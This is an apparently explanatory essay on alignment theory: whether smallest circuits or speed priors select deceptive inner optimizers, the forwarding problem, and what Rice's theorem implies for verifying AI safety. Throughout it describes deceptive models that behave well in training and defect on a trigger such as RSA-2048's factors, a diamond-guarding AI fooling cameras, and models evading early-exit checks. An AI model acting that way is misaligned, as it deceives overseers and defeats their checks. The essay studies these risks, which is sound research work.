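Rohin Shah, who reviewed the argument for a newsletter on alignment research, asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could have the policy built in. People train models to recognize cats because they can't write the recognizer directly, but the smallest circuit is selected from all possible circuits, including those that nobody would know how to write. Christiano was optimistic because he thought minimization removes any computation a task doesn't need. Shah argued that, by the same reasoning, it should remove the search and keep the resulting policy. With several tasks, the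 circuit could identify the current task and use the policy for it.

The extreme version of this design is a giant lookup table. If the environment is deterministic, the table only has to store the best sequence of actions. A sequence of fifty moves with four options each takes 100 bits. If a coin toss affects each move, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of tosses, about 10¹⁵, and a table that covers all of them would be far too large. Shah accepted that a plain table might fail in such cases, but he thought a similar design built from higher-level abstractions might still work and might avoid deception.

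Hubinger expects the smallest circuit to look like a lookup table at first and like a learner as the number of tasks grows. A table needs more gates for every task it covers, while a learner's size stays the same. In an invented example, the learner has a billion gates, made up of 1,000 rounds of adjustment at a million gates each, since a circuit without loops needs separate gates for every round. Each stored policy takes 10,000 gates. For 1,000 tasks, the stored policies need ten million gates, a hundredth of the learner's size. The two designs are the same size at 100,000 tasks. At a million tasks, the stored policies need ten billion gates, ten times the learner's size.

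It isn't hard to reach 100,000 tasks if the input includes training data. There are 131,072 ways to attach yes-or-no labels to just 17 photographs. Most of these follow no pattern, so they don't determine a right answer for an eighteenth photograph and hardly count as tasks. But with a few hundred photographs, there could easily be more than 100,000 sensible ways to label them.

The number of tasks above which the learner is smaller depends heavily on how much the stored policies have in common. Policies for recognizing cats and dogs could use the same gates to detect fur and eyes. If sharing meant that each further task needed only 100 more gates, the learner would be smaller only above ten million tasks, not counting the shared gates. Shah's abstractions are therefore a stronger alternative to the learner than the plain table is.

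A more serious problem is that the calculation compares only two designs, and the smallest circuit may be neither. For a million tasks, the calculation shows that the smallest circuit has at most a billion gates. To show that this circuit searches for policies, Hubinger would have to prove that every circuit that doesn't do so is larger, and he offers no such proof.

He does offer an example: finding the lowest point of any convex function, roughly any function shaped like a bowl. Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, works on all of them, and he would be "pretty surprised" if anything were faster. Shah agreed that no table could cover infinitely many functions, but pointed out that a real system faces only finitely many inputs. Even in the infinite case, he expected the fastest solution to combine very good heuristics. His intuition was that general-purpose optimization is very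 inefficient when the inputs have any reasonable structure.

Even if Hubinger is right about convex functions, the example supports only part of his argument. Gradient descent on a convex function finds a point, which can't be deceptive. The argument needs tasks for which the smallest circuit searches among policies, since a policy can behave well on some inputs and badly on others.

The comparison also relies on counting gates. A circuit's gate count includes every stored policy, even those the current input doesn't need. A program that can jump straight to an entry in a table of policies runs only the one it needs. It can pick out one of 100,000 tasks with 17 yes-or-no checks and then run a policy of 10,000 steps, while the learner takes a billion steps. If each check takes one step, the program stays faster than the learner until the number of tasks approaches 2 to the power of a billion.

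Hubinger drew this distinction in his reply to Shah, saying that a minimal circuit has to be small in width as well as depth, so a giant lookup table would not qualify. Shah first answered that a machine could simulate a circuit one gate at a time, which would make its running time proportional to the number of gates. He later withdrew the point because one such machine isn't necessarily typical. Hubinger also suspected that lookups in an enormous table would be slow. Still, his argument works much better for smallest circuits than for fastest programs, although his post often treats the two as the same.

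### Searching, or reproducing what a search would find

The dispute resumed in 2020, when alignment researchers discussed agents that seemed to have learned a learning algorithm. The agents tried slot machines with unknown payouts and then settled on the best one, even though their parameters no longer changed. Some researchers took this as evidence of an inner optimizer. Shah thought it showed only that a good policy's actions depend on its observations, just as a Pong program moves the paddle according to where the ball is.

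Abram Demski, who had started the discussion, used an example about weather to show why it is hard to distinguish learning from applying a good description of the data. Suppose rainy days always come in pairs. A model that knows this will predict rain after the first wet day. If longer wet spells are more likely to continue, the model's forecasts improve with every rainy day it sees, which looks a little like learning. Now suppose the pattern itself changes over time, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun, sometimes comes in long spells and sometimes repeats every third day. A model that predicts well through all these changes behaves much like a general learning algorithm, although it may only be applying one very good description of the weather. Demski thought that, at some level of complexity, a general way of adapting may be easier to learn than all the particular patterns.

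The difference matters for Hubinger's assumption because a circuit can adapt to a task without choosing among policies. If it computes a good response directly from its observations, there is no point at which it could choose a deceptive policy. Hubinger cites Ortega and colleagues (2019), who argue that learning to learn can arise spontaneously even when the data come from a single source. That makes it more likely that varied tasks produce learners, but it doesn't show that those learners search.

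Demski also suggested that a smallest circuit would never search. It would do something closer to memorizing what a search would find, using abstractions to compress the results. He was discussing Vanessa Kosoy's example of a game in which an opponent imitates a different agent during training. Kosoy objected that the circuit simulates an agent, which presumably searches. She pointed out that a circuit can reproduce t steps of a program using on the order of t² gates, which is much closer to running the search than to storing its answers.

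Demski accepted this and looked for the point at which memorizing the answers takes a smaller circuit than running the search. A full table of answers grows exponentially with the number of input bits, so the two are roughly tied if the search also takes exponential time. The table is smaller only if the search is slower than that. With 20 input bits, any table has a circuit of about two million gates, so (ignoring constant factors) the search needs a smaller circuit only if it takes fewer than about 1,450 steps. With 100 input bits the limit is above 10¹⁵ steps, and almost any practical search needs a smaller circuit than the table.

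That comparison assumes that the circuit must be right on every possible input. If it only has to be right on some inputs, memorizing the answers can take far fewer gates. Detecting one particular 100-bit input takes 99 AND gates, and one more gate adds its answer to the output. A million training examples therefore need at most 100 million gates, however large the full table is. A search would have to run for fewer than about 10,000 steps to need fewer gates than this. Like the figures for stored policies, these compare particular constructions, so they don't establish what the smallest circuit does.

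Memorizing would not necessarily make a circuit safe. Demski thought a circuit is just as worrying as a searching agent if it follows the same policy. Such a circuit isn't an inner optimizer, but it can still be a deceptive model. This concern applies to compressed versions of a policy, which continue to follow it on new inputs, but not to a bare table of training answers, which has no policy for inputs it doesn't list.

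In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski also argued that a system can have an ingredient of deception without searching. We can find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10 by setting its derivative, 2x − 6, to zero, which gives x = 3 without comparing any options. A model might similarly compute its actions directly from its goal and its knowledge of the world. Training could then raise the model's score by improving its knowledge while leaving its goal wrong, so that it cooperates in training because doing so serves that goal. If so, showing that the smallest circuits don't search would not show that they don't deceive.

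Hubinger considers his example quite natural, since it needs only an environment varied enough to require some learning to learn. But ordinary training keeps a network's size fixed and doesn't minimize the number of gates, so whether trained networks search is a separate, empirical question. At least some of them plan, and *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, examines how one of them does it.

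### Whether minimization is to blame

In 2021, Christiano returned to his *Open question* and asked whether selecting for small circuits can itself produce deception, or whether something else is always responsible. In Hubinger's example, the obvious cause is the search inside the circuit. Christiano described the example as a safe search that produces a model, which then runs an unsafe search for a second model. The second model usually does well on the examples that the first model sets aside to test it, since otherwise the first model would have scored badly in training. The second model fails only on inputs outside the original training.

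Whether minimization is responsible for the deception depends on what we compare the smallest circuit with. A larger circuit that contains the same learner would find the same deceptive policy, so dropping the preference for small circuits would not remove the deception. But suppose a million-gate check on the learned policies would catch the deceptive one. Adding it to a learner of a billion gates makes the circuit 0.1 per cent larger. If the check doesn't affect the score in training, selecting the smallest circuit rules it out, just as it ruled out the one-gate rule for approaching only red doors.

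Christiano cared about the question because a penalty on computation could still be useful if selecting for small circuits adds no deception of its own. The remaining task would be to make the searches inside those circuits use the same penalty. Hubinger calls this problem "forwarding the guarantee", and several later proposals try to solve it. Christiano didn't know whether a penalty could be passed down this way, but he thought it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't discourage researchers from trying the approach.

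## Combined penalties on length and running time

Counting gates fixes a particular balance between a model's length and its running time, but a penalty on programs could weigh the two differently. Several researchers have argued that the right balance would exclude deceptive models. Whether a penalty can do this depends largely on how steeply it rises with running time. The best-known combined penalty rises so slowly that it does very little to discourage search.

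### Levin complexity and the speed prior

The Levin complexity of a string x, written Kt(x), is the smallest sum of length in bits and log₂ of running time among all programs that output x. For a 100-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps (about a million), this sum is 120. Doubling a program's running time increases the sum by 1, as does adding one bit to its length.

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that are longer or take more time to run. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies one based on Kt. This prior gives a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t, so the program above has a weight of 2⁻¹²⁰.

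Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior with physics in mind. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he asked which universe we should expect to live in if a programmer with limited resources computes all of them. He argued that the probability of anything should fall in proportion to the computation it needs. On that view, seemingly random events such as neutron decay probably come from a short, fast program that nobody has found yet.

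His prior uses an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. Phase i runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of ℓ bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. The 100-bit program therefore gets the million steps it needs in phase 120. Each phase has half the weight of the one before, and within a phase, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Length therefore counts twice, as Filan and colleagues show, and the 100-bit program's weight is about 2⁻²²⁰ instead of 2⁻¹²⁰.

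Both versions penalize time only through its logarithm, so they offer limited protection against planners inside short programs. Xu guessed that 16 bytes, or 128 bits, might specify a universe with intelligent life. If simulating it took 2³⁰⁰ steps, a number with 91 digits, the program's Kt score would be only 428. An honest program of 1,000 bits would score at least 1,000 however fast it ran, so the penalty would favor the simulation.

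Filan and colleagues prove that when a deterministic, polynomial-time program generates a sequence, the number of wrong predictions made with the Kt-based prior grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. As with the simplicity prior, the bound limits how many errors occur but not when they occur. Both speed priors are computable, unlike the simplicity prior, but neither can be computed in polynomial time.

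Circuit size penalizes running time much more heavily than Kt does. A circuit that tests 2¹⁰⁰ candidates one after another would need separate gates for every test. A program can run the same few lines 2¹⁰⁰ times, which adds only 100 bits to its Kt.

### What search costs

Suppose the best program for a task is L bits long and runs for t steps. A different program could leave the solution out and search for it, if it can test whether a candidate works.

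With FAST, this search would finish running the solution in phase L + log₂ t. If no valid program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and the phases up to and including this one take fewer than twice that limit together. The search therefore takes about 2^(L+1) × t steps. If the searcher is c bits long, its Kt score is c + L + 1 + log₂ t, compared with L + log₂ t for the solution.

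With L = 100, t = 2²⁰ and c = 50, the searcher's Kt score is 171 and the solution's is 120. The searcher runs for 2¹²¹ steps instead of 2²⁰, but its score is only 51 bits higher, and 50 of those bits are its own code. The gap would still be 51 bits if the solution were a million bits long, because each bit of the solution that the searcher leaves out of its code doubles its running time, and those two changes cancel under Kt.

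The comparison reverses once there are two tasks with unrelated solutions. Storing both solutions takes 200 bits, while the same 50-bit searcher can find whichever one the current task needs. The table shows the scores under three penalties. It counts running time per task and ignores the few bits needed to choose between stored solutions.

| Penalty | One task, stored | One task, searched | Two tasks, stored | Two tasks, searched |
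|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length + log₂ time (Kt) | 120 | 171 | 220 | 171 |
| 2 × length + log₂ time (Schmidhuber) | 220 | 221 | 420 | 221 |
| Length + 1 bit per 2²⁰ steps | 101 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 201 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

Under Schmidhuber's prior, search scores almost as well as the stored solution even for a single task, and it scores better whenever the solution is more than about twice as long as the searcher. A penalty linear in time, like the one in the last row, excludes exhaustive search.

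Abram Demski drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar arithmetic in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018), using the Kt version of the prior. He assumed that an agent can be intelligent only by searching exhaustively or by having built-in knowledge that shortens the search, with each bit of knowledge halving the time. Under these assumptions, an agent that finds a solution by searching can't have more weight than the solution itself. Demski called the argument "very fake" and admitted that it is rather sad to conclude only that daemons are no more likely than the alternative.

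A commenter gave a counterexample to the assumption. Consider a system of equations with 100 unknowns, each zero or one, where each equation specifies only whether the sum of some of the unknowns is odd or even. Exhaustive search may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Gaussian elimination, the school method of removing one unknown at a time, takes on the order of a million steps, and its code is short no matter how many unknowns there are. The few bits needed to describe a method can therefore save far more time than Demski's assumption allows. Demski thought the assumption was probably false, and that the worst case for daemons would be forms of intelligence that don't look like search.

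His argument also compares a search with the single answer it finds. The two-task columns show that this comparison matters even if his assumption is true. An exhaustive searcher is an inner optimizer, though not necessarily a deceptive one, and it will run any candidate that passes its test.

### Storing a goal or working it out

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous 2022 post, applies a combined penalty to deceptive models. It compares three imaginary programs that use the same search procedure to choose actions.

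- The honest program stores a version of the training objective that works well in training, and pursues it.
- The slow deceptive program stores only a very simple goal of its own. In each episode, it works out that it has to pass training to achieve this goal, then works out what training rewards, and then does that.
- The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a check for whether it has left training, such as whether the factors of RSA-2048 are available. It pursues the training objective until the check succeeds.

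The fast deceptive program is longer than the honest one and, because of the check, also slower. Any penalty on length and time therefore disfavours it, just as minimizing gates removes the trigger circuit. The slow deceptive program is harder to rule out, because leaving out the training objective makes it shorter as well as slower.

Which of these two programs has the lower penalty depends on how steps are weighed against bits. Suppose the honest program needs 10,000 bits to store the training objective, the deceptive program needs a billion steps to work it out, and the rest of the episode takes either program another billion steps. Under Kt, the extra billion steps double the running time, which adds only one bit, so the deceptive program wins by 9,999 bits. If the penalty is instead one bit per 10,000 steps, the extra steps add 100,000 bits and the honest program wins by 90,000. The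 two are equal at one bit per 100,000 steps.

The author expects most reasonable exchange rates to favour the honest program, because rediscovering a fact by searching means considering several wrong answers first. That makes rediscovery slower than looking the fact up, but it doesn't show that the penalty for the extra time exceeds the penalty for the stored bits. The author also points to chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics have matched the benefit of an exponential increase in computing power. This suggests that stored knowledge can save a lot of time, which would greatly reduce a linear penalty on running time but barely change a logarithmic one.

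Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a reason to think far fewer than 10,000 bits are at stake. A capable deceptive model has to understand the training objective to act on it, so the honest model doesn't need to store that concept a second time. It only needs something like a pointer that makes the existing concept its goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become a goal. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any one of them, so a simpler goal saves at most about 50 bits if the honest goal takes an average number of bits to point to. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

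If the deceptive program in the example is 50 bits shorter, the honest program wins whenever the time penalty exceeds one bit per 20 million steps, so a much gentler penalty is enough. Kt still favours the deceptive program by 49 bits. But Carlsmith also notes that reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect may need extra parameters. If these take more than 50 bits, the deceptive program has no advantage in length either.

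His estimate assumes that models have a separate slot for a goal, an assumption he says he doesn't want to rely on. He is also sceptical of one consequence of the simplicity argument. If training strongly favoured the simplest possible goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, only because that goal was slightly easier to encode.

Adding up the penalties for a model's parts may also give the wrong total. For plain Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of two things together is close to the length for the first plus the extra length for the second once the first is known. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this principle, called symmetry of information, does not hold in general once programs have a time limit. The sum of "knowledge of the world" and "a goal, given that knowledge" may then overstate the lowest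 penalty a combined program can achieve, and an error of that kind matters when the comparison comes down to 50 bits.

Memory makes the time penalty even weaker. If a model can store information from one episode to the next, it can work out the training objective once and look it up afterwards. If working it out takes a billion steps, that averages 1,000 steps per episode over a million episodes. At one bit per 10,000 steps, the penalty is a tenth of a bit per episode. The anonymous author therefore recommends avoiding models with memory that persists between episodes.

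A commenter raised a different objection, using the example of an AI trained to guard diamonds. The AI learns that its owners check on the diamonds through cameras, and it will fool the cameras if it gets the chance. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case. The guard doesn't have to work out that good behaviour serves some separate goal, so a penalty on running time gives the honest program no obvious advantage over it. Like the agent that chases red things, it has learned something close to what training rewarded.

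### Which running time to penalize

A program may take ten steps on one input and a million on another, so a penalty on time also needs a rule for combining the step counts. Paul Colognese argues in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) for using the average over the training inputs rather than the maximum. Suppose four tasks need 100, 40, 30 and 30 steps, and a misbehaving program spends 20 extra steps scheming on each of the last three. Its average rises from 50 to 65, but its maximum is still 100, so a penalty on the maximum wouldn't discourage the scheming.

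Circuit depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, has the same weakness as the maximum. The detector in the trigger circuit can combine its 20 wires in five levels of gates while the rest of the circuit is still working, and flipping the output adds two more levels. If that output takes 50 levels and some other output takes 100, the circuit's depth stays at 100, so a depth penalty doesn't penalize the trigger. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* (2022) compares a depth penalty with one aimed at such detectors, which penalizes gates whose output never changes during training. A smallest circuit has no such gates, so this second penalty matters only for larger circuits.

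Colognese defines misbehaviour to exclude anything that improves a model's performance. It follows almost immediately that misbehaviour wastes time, but the definition leaves out the diamond guard and any model whose scheming shares its computation with useful work. He acknowledges that the fastest program available might still misbehave. He hopes that for every misbehaving program, the training process could also find an honest one that does the same useful work and nothing else.

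In principle, one could search only among programs below some average running time and raise the limit slowly until one of them performs well. But a network with a fixed number of layers does roughly the same amount of computation on every input, so engineers need a way to vary it. Colognese discusses letting a network run several times on the same task, using its earlier output as a scratchpad, and training it to use as few runs as possible. He also discusses adding outputs to the earlier layers and rewarding the network for answering early. He notes that a model that was already deceptive could defeat this second method by holding back a key detail until the last layers, which would give it more time to compute.

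The anonymous author proposes a version of the first method, in which the trainers start with very few runs per action and add more until performance is good. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this literature, objects that the increases would have to be very small. Suppose the honest program needs 10 runs and a shorter but slower deceptive one needs 12. If the trainers go from 9 runs to 10, only the honest program fits, but if they go from 8 to 13, both fit, and a preference for short programs then selects the deceptive one. The review adds that "good performance" is vague and that retraining at every step would probably take too much compute.

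### Penalizing time too much

A steep penalty on time favours the honest program over the slow deceptive one, but it also favours memorizing answers over working them out. Evan Hubinger makes this one of his main objections in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). His example is a model of perfect spheres bouncing around in a box. If the spheres only hit their neighbours in training, a fast model will check only neighbours for collisions. Among 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs, but only 5,000 pairs of neighbours if each sphere has ten. The shortcut is about a hundred times faster and gives the right answer throughout training, but it fails once the spheres mix. A short program would check every pair, since a rule about neighbours takes extra code.

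More varied training data would help, as Hubinger says, because a model that sees spheres mix in training has to handle the mixing. But the penalty may still be so weak that the model can still work out what training rewards, or so strong that the model memorizes. Nobody has shown that a suitable range in between always exists, or how to find it for a given task.

Hubinger sees circuit size as the best way around the tuning problem. Running time alone can't define a prior over programs, because infinitely many programs finish within any given number of steps and their weights would add up to infinity. One therefore has to add a penalty on length and choose its strength. Only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates, so gate count needs no second penalty. It also fixes the balance between length and time, but he knows of no reason to expect this balance to prevent deception, and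 no strong reason to think it doesn't.

He also cited evidence that the smallest neural network able to fit its training data often does worse on new data than a much larger one. If network size is a proxy for running time, a strong speed penalty would select these poor performers. A commenter replied that the experiments vary the width of a network's layers, not their number, so they barely change its speed if speed is measured by depth. Hubinger concluded that more bias towards speed would probably make models safer but might make them less capable, and he doubted that it could solve the problem alone.

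### The forwarding problem

Even a well-tuned penalty applies only to the model the trainers select. If that model runs its own search, the penalty may not carry over to whatever the search finds. A penalty "forwards" if the models it selects apply a similar penalty in their own searches. Hubinger's argument about smallest circuits relies on the possibility that a penalty does not forward, and *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* calls this the central problem in using a speed prior.

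Suppose a model tests 1,000 candidate policies for a million steps each, then runs the winner. If the winner takes two million steps when one million would do, the total of about a billion steps rises by only 0.1 per cent. Testing another 1,000 candidates to find a faster one would double the total. The fastest procedure is therefore to accept the first policy that works, even if it spends much of its running time scheming.

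The review quotes a suggestion that the outer penalty might also constrain the inner search, since training can change both. In this example it would, but that would save only 0.1 per cent of the running time, which lowers Kt by about 0.0014 of a bit. Hubinger expects a fast search to favour policies that are easy to reach, which are likely to be simple and perhaps deceptive.

A solution would be a penalty that reproduces itself, so that the best searcher under it uses the same penalty in its own search. The review describes James Lucassen's attempt to find one, using a simple kind of search as a model. In each round, the search starts the next program on a list and runs every program it has started for one more step. Program 1,000, which needs 5,000 steps, finishes in about round 6,000. Program 4,000, which needs 100 steps, finishes in about round 4,100 and wins. If each program instead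 runs for ten steps per round, the order is reversed, with program 1,000 finishing in about round 1,500 and program 4,000 in about round 4,010.

A small change in the settings can therefore abruptly switch the search from a fast program to a slow one earlier in the list. This makes a self-reproducing penalty hard to find by gradual adjustment, and many standard theorems that guarantee such fixed points require outputs to change smoothly with inputs. According to the review, this is why the model gave no usable insight into forwarding.

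Lucassen also tried restricting circuits to trees, in which each gate's output can go to only one other gate. The hope is that a tree can't share parts between tasks, so the smallest tree for many tasks would have to contain the smallest tree for each. He judged trees too limited for interesting problems, but trees can also share parts between tasks. For example, if input c selects between two tasks whose right outputs are a AND z and b AND z, each task alone takes one gate. The joined tree can use three gates to select a or b and a fourth, shared by both tasks, to combine the result with z.

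No tree can do this with fewer than four gates. It needs a, b and z at least once each, and c at least twice, because changing c from zero to one sometimes turns the output on and sometimes turns it off. Combining at least five inputs takes at least four gates. Every smallest tree therefore uses z only once, for both tasks, whereas two separate one-gate trees with a selector would take five gates. A tree can't send one gate's output to two places, but it can use the same gate for different tasks, which is what a learner needs to do.

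## The argument that no general proof can exist

The arguments so far concern which models a preference for small size or high speed would select. A separate objection is that nobody could check whether the selected model is free of inner optimizers, because no general method can determine what programs do. This objection relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which has a short proof but covers less than people often claim.

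### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some programs compute functions with a given property and others do not, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its function has that property. One such property is giving a wrong answer on some input outside the specification.

The proof shows that a checker for the property would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Suppose someone has a checker that reports whether any given program is deceptive. Take a specification with finitely many listed inputs, and a deceptive program D that is right on all of them and misbehaves elsewhere. For any Turing machine M, started on a blank tape, we can write a program Q that works as follows:

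1. If the specification lists the input, output the stored right answer.
2. Otherwise, run M.
3. If M stops, output whatever D outputs for this input.

We can write Q without knowing whether M stops. If M stops, Q computes the same function as D, so Q is deceptive. If M runs forever, Q is right on every listed input and gives no output on any other, so it never does anything wrong. We could therefore use the checker on Q to find out whether M stops. No algorithm can do that for every M, so the checker can't exist. Q meets the specification in both cases, so checking only programs that have passed training would not help.

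If silence outside training counts as deceptive, we replace D with a safe program, and Q is then safe exactly when M stops. The general proof in *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) makes the same choice. If a program that never outputs anything has the property in question, step 3 uses a program that lacks it, and vice versa.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more direct argument. For any supposed checker, one can build a model that contains a copy of it. The model runs the checker on its own code, then behaves badly if the result is "aligned" and well if the result is "misaligned", so the checker is wrong about this model either way.

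### Behaviour and structure

Rice's theorem does not apply directly to inner optimizers, because they are defined by their structure. A tic-tac-toe program that searches through all possible continuations can compute the same function as one that looks up its moves in a table, but only the first is an inner optimizer.

Discussions of AI safety often blur this distinction. Melo and colleagues say that Rice's theorem covers the question of whether a neural network ever reaches a certain internal state, but two networks that compute the same function can differ on this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the opposite mistake. It treats structural properties as decidable, giving the example of having at most 100 states. That is true of facts one can check by reading a program's text, but not of facts about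 what happens when the program runs.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program ever uses its planning routine. For any machine M, one can write a program that runs M and then calls a planning routine. This program reaches the routine exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that answered the question for every program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

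A purely textual definition would avoid this problem, because anyone can check whether a program contains a particular planning routine line for line. But a program may contain the routine without ever calling it, or contain a rewritten version that the check misses. If we widen the definition to cover any routine that computes the same function as the original, it depends on behaviour, and Rice's theorem applies.

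### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made the best-known use of these ideas in AI safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then calls a routine that harms people. They assume that running T does no harm itself because T is isolated from the world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm anyone.

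This theorem is correct, but it concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. It also points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable.

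Even if we grant the assumption, it seems too weak to rule out a proof. A system that can simulate any machine inside a sealed environment but never acts on the result is safe, even though the simulated machine may be as unpredictable as any program. HaltHarm is dangerous because its harmful step comes straight after the simulation. Proving a real system safe would require examining what it does with the results of its simulations, and the theorem does not show that this is impossible.

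Alfonseca and colleagues also require a containment strategy to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. If we drop the second requirement, a checker can return "safe" when it finds a proof and "unknown" otherwise, and its owners can block every program it doesn't mark safe. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one.

This is close to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its requirements. Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification useless for a superintelligence. They argue that it works only for restricted classes of program, while a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. The size of that input is a serious practical problem. The language matters less, because people can still write verifiable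 programs in a language that also allows unverifiable ones.

### Programs that always halt

The proofs above rely on programs that might run forever, so an obvious remedy is to require every program to halt. Melo and colleagues recommend this, and claim that once an AI system is sure to halt, its alignment and other properties become decidable. A simple program shows that the claim is false in general. For any machine M, it works as follows:

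1. Let n be the length of the input.
2. Run M for n steps.
3. If M has stopped by then, act as a planner. Otherwise, act as a safe model.

This clocked program always halts if the planner and the safe model do. If M never halts, the program never plans. If M halts after n steps, the program plans on every input of length n or more. An algorithm that could tell whether such programs ever plan would therefore solve the halting problem.

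Suppose M is the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The clocked program then behaves safely on every input shorter than 47,176,870 bits, or about 5.9 megabytes, and plans on every input at least that long. It is also fast, since its clock adds only about one step per bit of input. Restricting the check to fast programs therefore does not make it decidable either.

The theory behind this example is well established. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) studies functions computed by programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Such programs always halt, but no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it outputs zero on some input, because these programs can test whether a given machine has stopped by step t.

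Requiring programs to halt makes some questions about their behavior decidable, so Rice's theorem is false for these programs. For example, running a program shows whether it outputs zero on a particular input. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) identifies exactly which properties are decidable in languages whose programs all halt. Some of these properties depend only on a fixed, finite list of outputs. Others limit how complex the first n outputs may be, with a limit that rises without bound as n grows. These are decidable because a program's place in the list of all programs caps the complexity of its outputs, so only finitely many values of n need checking. But whether a program ever goes wrong on any input is generally undecidable.

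The table shows how the answer changes with the restrictions on the programs.

| Programs | Right on a finite list of inputs? | Ever wrong on any input? |
|---|---|---|
| Any program | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Always halt, inputs of any length | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Always halt, inputs of L bits | Decidable | Decidable with 2^L runs |
| May not halt, m bits of memory including the input | Decidable | Decidable, since there are at most 2^m states |

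In the last row, a program that runs for more steps than it has states must have repeated a state, so it will never stop.

Melo and colleagues use a fixed input length, L, in their main example, a neural network that does the same amount of computation on every input. They acknowledge that checking all 2^L inputs is decidable but impractical. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images.

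They also discuss language models that act as agents. A single answer ends after a fixed number of steps, but a program that keeps calling the model may never stop, so they suggest a counter that limits the whole run. This works if the limit is the same for every input, because a program that takes at most T steps can read at most T bits, which leaves finitely many cases to check. It does not work for the clocked program, because that program's limit grows with the input.

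They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the system's objective that grows over time until no reward could outweigh it. Stopping would then be the best choice for a system that pursues the stated objective. But this guarantees nothing about a model that has learned a different objective, which is the problem inner optimizers raise.

### Systems of every size, and systems that change

Gumbau Mezquita argues against Melo and colleagues that a guarantee for one finite system doesn't extend to finite systems of every size. He relies on a 1950 theorem about first-order logic, a standard formal language for describing objects and the relations between them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. His proof describes a machine's run as a grid with one row per step. A finite grid ending in a halt exists only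 if the machine halts. The clocked program illustrates the same point. We can check it at any one input length, but no algorithm can check every such program at all lengths.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. He concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program known to be safe now will still be safe after that modification. He also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

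This conclusion doesn't follow. In his example, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and each modification removes the answers to all inputs except one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right every time. A certificate can also stay valid while a system changes. For example, a program that adds the next square number to its table each day never stops changing, but a short proof by induction shows that its table will never contain an error.

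### Building models from proven parts

Melo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from undecidability. They argue that engineers should build models that are safe by design instead of checking arbitrary ones afterwards. Engineers would start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and a set of operations that provably preserve it. These would yield infinitely many models, all with the property. For example, each layer of a simple neural network takes a fixed amount of time, so any finite stack of layers does too.

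The reasoning is sound, but it is hard to find operations that preserve the right property. We can bound the running time of a whole from the running times of its parts, but parts that behave well often combine into a whole that does not. Every gate in the trigger circuit works correctly as an AND, OR or NOT gate, yet the circuit still gives the wrong output whenever its trigger pattern appears.

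Their other design avoids this difficulty with a filter. A "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output that it accepts. If the model and the judge always halt, one can prove, without understanding the model, that the combined system never gives an output the judge would reject.

The guarantee depends on how reliable the judge is, and Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that checks one output at a time could also miss a plan spread over many outputs, each harmless by itself. The filter controls the model's behaviour but doesn't change its structure, so the model may still be an inner optimizer.

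### Why nobody can certify a long shortest program

Undecidability also affects the search for shortest programs, because no program can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, for every string x. Suppose such a program exists and is 10,000 bits long. A second program could use it to check every string in order and print the first one for which K(x) is greater than a million. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. But the second program would be only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, so it would print a string that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction.

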